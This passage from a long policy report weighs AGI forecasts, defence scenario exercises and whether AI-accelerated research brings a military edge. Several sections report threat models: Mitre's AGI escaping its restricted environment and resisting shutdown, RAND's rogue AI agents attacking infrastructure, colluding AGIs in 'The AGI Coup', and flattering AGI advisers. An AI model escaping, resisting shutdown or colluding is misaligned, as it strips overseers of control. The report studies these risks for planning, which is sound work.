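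Some of the movement in the Metaculus median may come from new forecasters joining. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August, when the median was July 2032. They also disagreed widely, and in October the middle half of the forecast ran from 2028 to 2045.

### Surveys of researchers and officials

The largest survey of AI researchers is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. AI Impacts, the research project that ran it, has asked nearly the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116.

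If machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. Nothing about AI can therefore explain the 69-year gap between researchers' dates for the two. Researchers evidently answer differently when they think about occupations, so neither date should be treated as their settled opinion.

National security practitioners expect AGI much earlier. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Nearly nine in ten had worked for the US government. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for the move to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 people said it would never happen.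 The median gap between the two events was five years, which need not equal the six years between the two medians.

| Survey | When people answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general" AI | October 2032 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | Human-level in all domains | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
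| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

The definition affects the date most when it contains the word "every", as the institute's does, because the date then depends on the desk job that is hardest to automate. Security practitioners could decide for themselves what "human-level" meant. Politicians sometimes use an even less demanding standard. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 and was now expected to do so in 2026. A system could approach human reasoning and still be decades from meeting the institute's definition.

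Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give to recent trends. The institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that rate, so the task length had to double 2.4 more times. The median expert answered 2030, which implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months. Superforecasters answered 2028, which implies a doubling every 8 to 13 months. METR had measured a doubling every four to seven months for tasks completed with 50% success.

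The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which would mean a doubling about every seven months, but they didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which would require progress to slow to about a quarter of that speed. Some may expect such a slowdown, but others may not have compared their answers. Claude Mythos Preview came close to their 2026 figure before the survey closed.

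Another reason is who chooses to answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks, and 85% of those who replied work on AI risks and opportunities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely, supported the survey. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who think AI is important. Even so, several respondents rejected the whole subject, and one wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

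Survey answers also go out of date. A journal published the 2023 researcher survey in October 2025, two years after respondents completed it. AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 came out. Even the spring 2026 surveys predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which moved Lifland's median by three years.

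Yet 74% of the institute's panellists who forecast AI's effect on society in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as experts did.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong design. He argues that errors accumulate because the models produce text one piece at a time. If each step had a 0.1% chance of an uncorrectable mistake, a thousand-step answer would be right 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). He also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video and use that knowledge to plan.

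The arithmetic holds only if mistakes can't be corrected. If a model corrects nine errors in ten, its chance of getting through the thousand steps rises to 90%. Models can run their own code and fix what fails, which helps to explain why time horizons have grown. LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, but the institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. His own forecast is also earlier than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Even a full decade would be earlier than the institute's median.

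Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data, and that making them bigger will not fix this. Many of the officials whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed had similar complaints. One referred to the "inherent fragility of probabilistic systems", and many regarded invented facts as intrinsic to these models. Unreliability matters more in defence than in most work, because a commander can't depend on a system that fails half the time.

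Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a way to estimate how much the need for reliability would delay AGI. In 2025 he found that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. On that model, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are about one sixty-ninth as long as those it can complete half the time. Task length would have to double 6.1 times to close that gap, which would take about two years if it doubles every four months, or three and a half if it doubles every seven.

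The real delay would probably be longer, because Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, but for GPT-5 it was only 18%. But if horizons at every success rate keep growing at similar speeds, unreliability postpones AGI by years rather than decades. Marcus would have to argue that reliability will stop improving to defend a much later date. So far it has improved quickly. The best 80% horizon rose more than sevenfold from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, although part of that increase came from METR changing its tasks.

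Ord also expects progress to slow because its inputs cannot keep growing so fast. He calculates from published data on how models improve with size that halving a language model's prediction error takes about a million times as much computing. Companies have found cheaper gains in reinforcement learning and in letting models work longer on each problem. But reinforcement learning cannot keep growing so fast either, and working longer makes every answer cost more, which counts against the cost cap in the institute's definition.

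One reply is that small reductions in prediction error have brought large gains in useful ability, so the million-fold figure exaggerates the difficulty. Another is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and AI now helps them do it. Ord and the AI Futures Project differ mainly on whether that help can outweigh the slowdown in inputs, and METR's evidence from a single company does not resolve the question.

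Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is important but expect it to spread slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Slow adoption does not by itself delay AGI under the institute's definition, which requires only that the system be on sale. But it could delay capability in fields where AI has to learn from use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, gathered experience gradually because they could not safely put early versions on every road.

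AI companies are the exception, since they can use a new model the day they finish training it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest against forecasts of automated AI research. It is stronger against forecasts about law, medicine or government work, and it also applies to armies.

### What panels have asked about war and state control

Several panels have asked about security, but few of their questions produce a probability that AI will cause a particular event.

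Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% thought it would lower that risk, and 27% were uncertain. When asked how AI would reshape conflict, 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, 15% expected no significant change, and 32% were unsure. Forty-two people answered the optional section on cybersecurity, and 57% of them expected AI to favour attackers. The optional section on nuclear weapons also had 42 respondents, and 76% of them expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability.

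The 54% is the share of people who expect the risk of a crisis to rise, not the chance of a crisis. All of them might think it will rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

Another survey, which Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked what international conflict would do to AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 60% of respondents said that nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands, and 53% said the same of a US–China conflict. The respondents did not give a probability that either would happen.

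Respondents also split over how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, with 54% expecting dozens and 46% only two or three. The majority depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected two or three, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64. The majority is too narrow to give defence planners much guidance on whether one country can keep a lead.

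Forecasting questions about Taiwan generally leave AI out. The consensus crowd forecast at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1% chance of a Chinese invasion, blockade or attack on the main island between December 2025 and June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of nearly 450 experts, covers both conflict over Taiwan and human-level AI in the next decade. Estimates of how likely each is don't show whether forecasters think one would cause the other.

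The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to giving numbers a government could use. In a survey run from 19 May to 10 June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The threshold is low for a forecast about national security, since an industrial accident could meet it.

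The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would be a much weaker form of state control than taking over a laboratory. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released both models.

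The institute also asked for separate forecasts under fast and slow AI progress. Experts expected the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and $46 billion if it advances slowly. The FBI's figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion, so they expected losses to more than double even with slow progress. Under rapid progress, they also saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

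METR (2025) and the institute tried the same method in a pilot on the effects of faster AI research, with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. It would also work for war. A panel could estimate the chance of a US–China war by 2035 if AGI exists by 2030, and the chance if it does not. Some of the difference between the two estimates would still come from other things, because in a world that builds AGI by 2030, the two governments may also already be spending heavily to beat each other.

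## How do defence researchers and intelligence agencies assess the effects?

Defence researchers usually assume that AGI arrives, work out what problems it would cause, and watch how officials handle a simulated crisis. They rarely estimate how likely those problems would be if AGI arrived, as a forecasting panel could. Intelligence agencies do attach probabilities to their judgements about AI, but often on narrower questions than how AGI would affect the balance of power.

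### RAND's five problems

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd listed five security problems in a February 2025 paper, and Mitre based his Senate testimony on it a month later.

A wonder weapon is a sudden AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive military edge. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. The phrase comes from Cold War planning, in which a splendid first strike would destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. The cyber version would leave the enemy's missiles intact unless it also reached the systems that control them.

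A systemic shift is a slower change in the balance of power that comes from adopting AI widely. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether armies do better with central or local command. A country that relies on hidden submarines, for example, would lose a lot if AI made them easy to find, even if that country had built the best AI.

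The problem of empowered non-experts is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step of making a dangerous weapon to someone who could not otherwise follow the instructions. Mitre gives the example of virulent malware. He acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but says AI agents may also help with some of the work.

Mitre uses "artificial entities" to mean AI systems that act independently enough to count as actors in world affairs. He imagines an AGI that is good at programming, breaks out of its restricted environment and operates across the internet. If its goals differed from those of its operators, it might resist being turned off, because it could not achieve its own goals once it was off.

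Instability would come from the race to build AGI. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first or build up its forces. Mitre points out that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology. Instability can therefore occur even if AGI is impossible. The invented example earlier assumed that none of the five problems could happen without AGI, so its 16% chance of at least one of them would be too low.

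Mitre offered the list as a way to evaluate the National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon was about to write. A planner could ask how any policy would affect each problem. If the United States started a secret crash programme to build AGI first, it would have a better chance of getting a wonder weapon before China, and secrecy would keep the model away from terrorists. But most of the armed forces could not learn to use a model they were not allowed to see. Hurried engineers would have less time to make sure they could control it, and China might hear of the programme and see it as a threat. Publishing the finished model for anyone to download would reverse several of these effects. American forces could adopt it quickly, but so could Chinese forces and terrorists.

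The list helps planners spot policies that solve one problem by making another worse. It does not help them decide whether such a policy is worthwhile, because that depends on how likely and how damaging each problem is.

### Why RAND gives no date

Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". A date for crossing it would mean little if nobody could tell when a company had done so. Mitre and Predd also expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not it ever qualifies as AGI. Experts and policymakers at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the dangers grow as systems become more capable and do not depend on a single milestone.

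A strategy can reasonably leave out the date of AGI's arrival when the danger grows gradually, because a model that helps amateurs write malware is dangerous even if it can't do other work, such as accounting. Timing matters more for wonder weapons, which Mitre defines by their sudden appearance, and for military equipment that takes a long time to build. If the strategy gives no date, whoever writes the budget has to guess one. A navy can spend more than a decade designing and building a new class of submarine, so if it orders one now, it is betting that AI will not make submarines easy to find soon after they enter service.

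Other researchers at RAND do give a period. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which is easier to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for every desk job. "Plausible" still isn't a probability, but the navy can at least tell from a range of years that its submarines would be affected. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when it will arrive.

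### Eight scenarios

When researchers cannot predict which future is coming, they can describe several and identify what distinguishes them. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios. They reviewed existing literature, drafted the scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, including former policymakers. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

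The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains power as a result.

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

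The cost of building AGI accounts for much of the difference between the scenarios Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier. If AGI needs huge data centres, only large companies and rich states can build it, and the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems. If it is cheap, or if thieves steal the models, criminals and political radicals get it too, and governments have to deal with all of them at once.

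The two scenarios in which the United States gains power differ in whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps up with attack, so Washington lets companies spread AGI widely at home and among allies, and people use it to protect themselves. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development. Foreign rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it.

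Authoritarian Advantage assumes that AGI helps dictatorships more than democracies. In this scenario, China uses AGI to watch its citizens and replace low-skilled workers, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues add that AGI could solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear. They suppose that an AGI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful. This is doubtful, since a model trained to please its user might flatter him as his ministers do. The assumption of loyalty also conflicts with The AGI Coup, in which companies rush to deploy AGIs that cooperate with one another and become too essential to turn off.

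The two scenarios in which development stops involve a disaster or the threat of war. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident damages critical infrastructure, and governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI and includes inspections of data centres. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears it is falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare China's motives to Japan's before Pearl Harbor.

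Some scenarios don't fit their labels well. The treaty in The Corked Bottle only slows development, because the United States and China both continue in secret. Cold War 2 ends in rough parity but counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its lead. The United States gains power in two of the eight scenarios, but that does not mean it has a one in four chance of doing so. Pavel and colleagues also warn that the number of developers and the outcome affect each other, and that the scenarios may focus too much on technical questions because most of the people they interviewed were AI experts.

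The scenarios are more useful for identifying a policy's assumptions. In RAND's method, called assumption-based planning, planners list the assumptions behind a plan and then choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption was failing. One assumption of the coalition scenario is that the United States and its allies can keep advanced chips from China. If Chinese companies started training equally good models on Chinese chips, anyone relying on that scenario would need to reconsider their strategy. Pavel and colleagues say it is also unclear whether being first matters, because a close follower might get most of the benefits.

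### The Day After exercises

In RAND's exercises, participants make decisions in response to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise from the Day After AGI series about a cyberattack by runaway AI, which was run four times over two months from spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

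Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Everyone in the last run had worked in government, whereas the third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

The exercise begins 12 to 18 months in the future with an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question an expert, discuss what to do and agree on advice for the president. A week later in the story, investigators have found that the attackers were AI agents acting without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

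In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| Runaway AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

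The United States could not mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. In a hypothetical case, analysts might give a 60% chance that China is responsible for an attack, 25% that terrorists are, and 15% that an AI is acting alone. If the president then mobilises against China, there is a 40% chance that he is preparing to fight a country whose help he needs. Players therefore wanted a way to identify the source of an AI attack quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting power grids and military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. When they feared further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive action.

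In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and would presumably destroy much of what the players were trying to save. Some thought the agents were already so widespread that an effective response might be nearly impossible. In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others objected that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

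The players kept asking for things they believed the government lacked: a list of infrastructure to disconnect first, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing runaway AI. They also wanted to know which robots and vehicles they could shut down without shutting down everything. That would need the cooperation of the manufacturers, some of them foreign. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and so would have to keep developing it during the attack.

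Another exercise in the series addresses Mitre's question of what the government would do if a company announced AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which players learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks for government support.

Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Their advice then depended largely on whether they thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so were more willing to help American companies at the risk of destabilising relations with China, and to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players with the same information recommended nearly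 opposite policies because they disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, a question on which there is little evidence.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to find out which facts a decision depends on and which plans are missing. If former officials who have advised presidents cannot work out how to disconnect a compromised water system, the government should find out whether anyone can. This would be useful however likely a robot insurgency is, because a human attacker could compromise the same system.

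Exercises don't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decide what happens. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because the potential damage is large, and they say it is unclear how loss of control would come about. The players' choices also don't show what China would do, because everyone plays an American official. The fictional investigators become certain of the culprit within a week, but real ones may argue for months.

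The design influences the findings too. The designers hid the attacker's identity, so it is unsurprising that the players said they needed to identify the attacker. It is more informative that their preferred responses were incompatible. The players' requests for a capability also don't show that it would help. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If they make much the same choices as before, the government should probably spend its money on something else. Even then, a handful of two-hour meetings would provide weak evidence, since differences between groups could easily come from who took part.

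RAND invited many of the players because they had worked on AI policy or shown interest in it, so they may take the danger more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Donors known for their concern about AI catastrophes, including Open Philanthropy and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, provided some of the funding. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### The Canadian workshop

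RAND's eight scenarios assume that AGI is possible and transformative. Participants in a Canadian workshop also considered what would happen if progress stopped. The Centre for International Governance Innovation ran the workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

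The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes five possible rates of progress to 2030, from a stall at today's level to superintelligence. Combining these with high or low control and with one, several or many developers would give 30 futures. The organisers picked five, because they thought these would bring out neglected dangers:

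| Scenario for 2030 | AI capability and control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
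| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030. Most panels expect even AGI to come much later, which is a reason not to read the list as a forecast.

The policies that suit these futures also conflict. If AI progress stalls, a government should strengthen its cyber defences and encourage businesses to adopt AI. To avoid a rogue superintelligence, it should stop anyone from building one. The workshop report recommends that governments do both, by promoting reliable, controllable tools while preventing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. This could work only if officials could tell a useful tool from a forbidden system before a company finished building it. The report recommends that scientists define the thresholds, but they have not agreed on a definition of AGI.

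Treating control as a separate variable improves on RAND's table, which has no column for it. Officials can ask whether a policy designed for a race between two countries would still make sense if neither could control what it built. The answer matters a great deal to Canada, which cannot decide how fast American or Chinese companies develop AI. The workshop report therefore suggests that other governments start laying the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

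### How intelligence agencies express a forecast

American intelligence analysts use a standard probability scale, on which "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "almost certain" means 95–99%. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

The agencies were nearly certain that China had a strategy to become the most influential AI power, but they did not say in that sentence how likely it was to work. A country could also achieve that goal without building AGI, by selling cheap, ordinary AI systems all over the world.

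In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a more direct forecast of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It judged that advanced cyberattacks automated from start to finish were unlikely in that period, and that skilled people would still have to be involved. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, so a minister who took it to mean "no" would have ignored a substantial risk. On the American scale, the same word means 20–45%, so allies can infer different probabilities from each other's assessments.

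The British forecast covers about two years and one kind of attack, so it is much easier to check than a claim about AGI and the balance of power. The agency could also base it on what attackers were already doing. That approach offers little help in forecasting Mitre's wonder weapon, because it would be a sudden new capability that attackers had not yet used.

AGI is also an awkward subject for intelligence agencies because they are best at discovering what foreign governments are hiding, while many of the most capable models come from private American companies. American agencies might have to rely on what an American laboratory chooses to tell them, even if they know a good deal about a Chinese one. Mitre described the government's lack of a role in developing the technology as a challenge, and said officials needed to understand the technology's current state. The players in RAND's exercise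 about a company claiming to have AGI also wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its staff

The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* describes the strategy and was published that October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The strategy calls for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for developing AI, and directs the department to measure how new tools affect its missions. It also says the department should use models without company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

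These instructions are about adopting AI quickly, and most of them would make sense whether AGI arrived in 2030 or never. In RAND's terms, they prepare for a systemic shift. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI. One of the best known is Maven, which identifies objects in images and video so that commanders can locate them. Others include automatic target recognition and AI agents.

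GAO's auditors examined whether the Pentagon could use such systems responsibly and found that it had few people to do the work. By February 2026, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

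The auditors also questioned officials from ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Finding a risk can also reflect careful work. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a system that performs well in tests may fail when an enemy changes tactics.

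The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that troops adopt systems faster when they have reason to trust them. This is probably true of systems that choose targets, since a commander who has seen one fail may stop using it. If so, the empty posts could slow the adoption that the January strategy is meant to speed up, even if a small oversight office causes fewer delays.

The shortage would also matter in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where players needed to know quickly whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true. The responsible AI division's job includes testing and evaluation, but three people could not examine a frontier model in a few days while also advising on 378 projects. The Commerce Department also tests frontier models, so the Pentagon would not have to do it alone.

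### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress created a committee in the fiscal 2026 defence law to give it a longer-term view from the Pentagon. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must study the routes to AGI and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's, including how people would keep authority over them. Its report was not yet due in December 2026.

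The law requires the committee to analyse where AI is heading, which takes forecasting, and to write a policy for AGI, which takes contingency planning. RAND has tried to keep these two jobs apart. The committee could test its policy against RAND's five problems. Mitre left the date of AGI's arrival open, but the committee will have trouble doing the same because its leaders also help decide what the Pentagon buys. They will have to choose between submarines, data centres and backup communications before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

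## Would the first country with AGI gain a decisive military advantage?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals without fear of effective retaliation. The best-known argument that advanced AI would provide one is Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which he expects to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year lead he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

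His argument depends on five premises:

1. Automated AI R&D turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability.
2. The leader keeps that gap open.
3. The leader turns the capability into working weapons and trained forces before its rivals adapt.
4. Those forces can prevent nuclear retaliation.
5. The leader is able and willing to use them.

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown a lot in 2026. The claim about nuclear retaliation is the weakest of the five. If it is false, the country with the best AI still can't safely attack a nuclear-armed rival.

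### Does AI research speed itself up?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A few weeks earlier, his company, Anthropic, had said in its August risk report that its models had not reached a threshold it watches for, at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains this in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Both statements can be true, since research can get much faster without doubling its pace.

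METR's November assessment put Anthropic very close to its threshold. The Indian Express gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times, a little further from the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has crossed it, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was also confident that growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not explain the change, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

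The pace of AI progress could double and then stop rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding researchers and chips. Each improvement makes AI better at research but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder to find. The paper calculates that each extra point on an Epoch AI capability index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating. It roughly estimates that each point has actually added 9% since coding agents appeared.

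In the simplest version of the model, each point makes further progress about 15% harder but research only 9% more productive, so the next point arrives about 5% more slowly. After ten points, progress would have slowed by about 40%. If each point instead made research 20% more productive, progress would be about 50% faster after ten points. Whether progress keeps slowing or keeps accelerating therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the productivity gain, which is poorly measured.

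Cunningham and colleagues, who published seven weeks before METR's assessment, think the gain has been rising. But METR's result does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they die away. Progress can be rapid below 1, and a company can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. A government that watches only the speed of progress could therefore conclude that a company has passed 1 when it hasn't, or miss that it has.

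Something other than coding seems to be holding research back. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by June its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. If the code is anywhere near as useful as before but progress has only doubled, other things must be limiting the pace. Cunningham and colleagues list several candidates, including computing power for experiments, data, and human judgement. Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without people but might be able to "in the near future", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

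Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on AI improving at more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy, and point out that narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, mostly ones a computer can mark. Designing a quieter torpedo is different, because engineers eventually have to test it in water to measure its noise.

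Suppose, though, that military technology does accelerate, and that the follower goes through the same acceleration later than the leader. The table shows how far behind the follower would be, measured in years of progress at the pace before the acceleration.

| Follower's delay | Gap at twice the old pace | Gap at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |
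| 30 months | 5 years | 25 years |

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the old pace. Even at that speed, the leader would need to be two or three years ahead to match the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. Amodei thinks American companies are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would equal five to ten years of progress at the old pace, which could still be enough to win battles.

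Aschenbrenner also argues that a shorter lead could be enough. If AI goes from human-level to far superhuman within months, he thinks the first superintelligences might disable a rival's forces by hacking them, before anyone has built a new weapon. Such an attack would be an example of Mitre's wonder weapon. It would avoid most of the delays in making and adopting equipment, but hacking alone would have to accomplish nearly everything.

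### Can the leader stay ahead?

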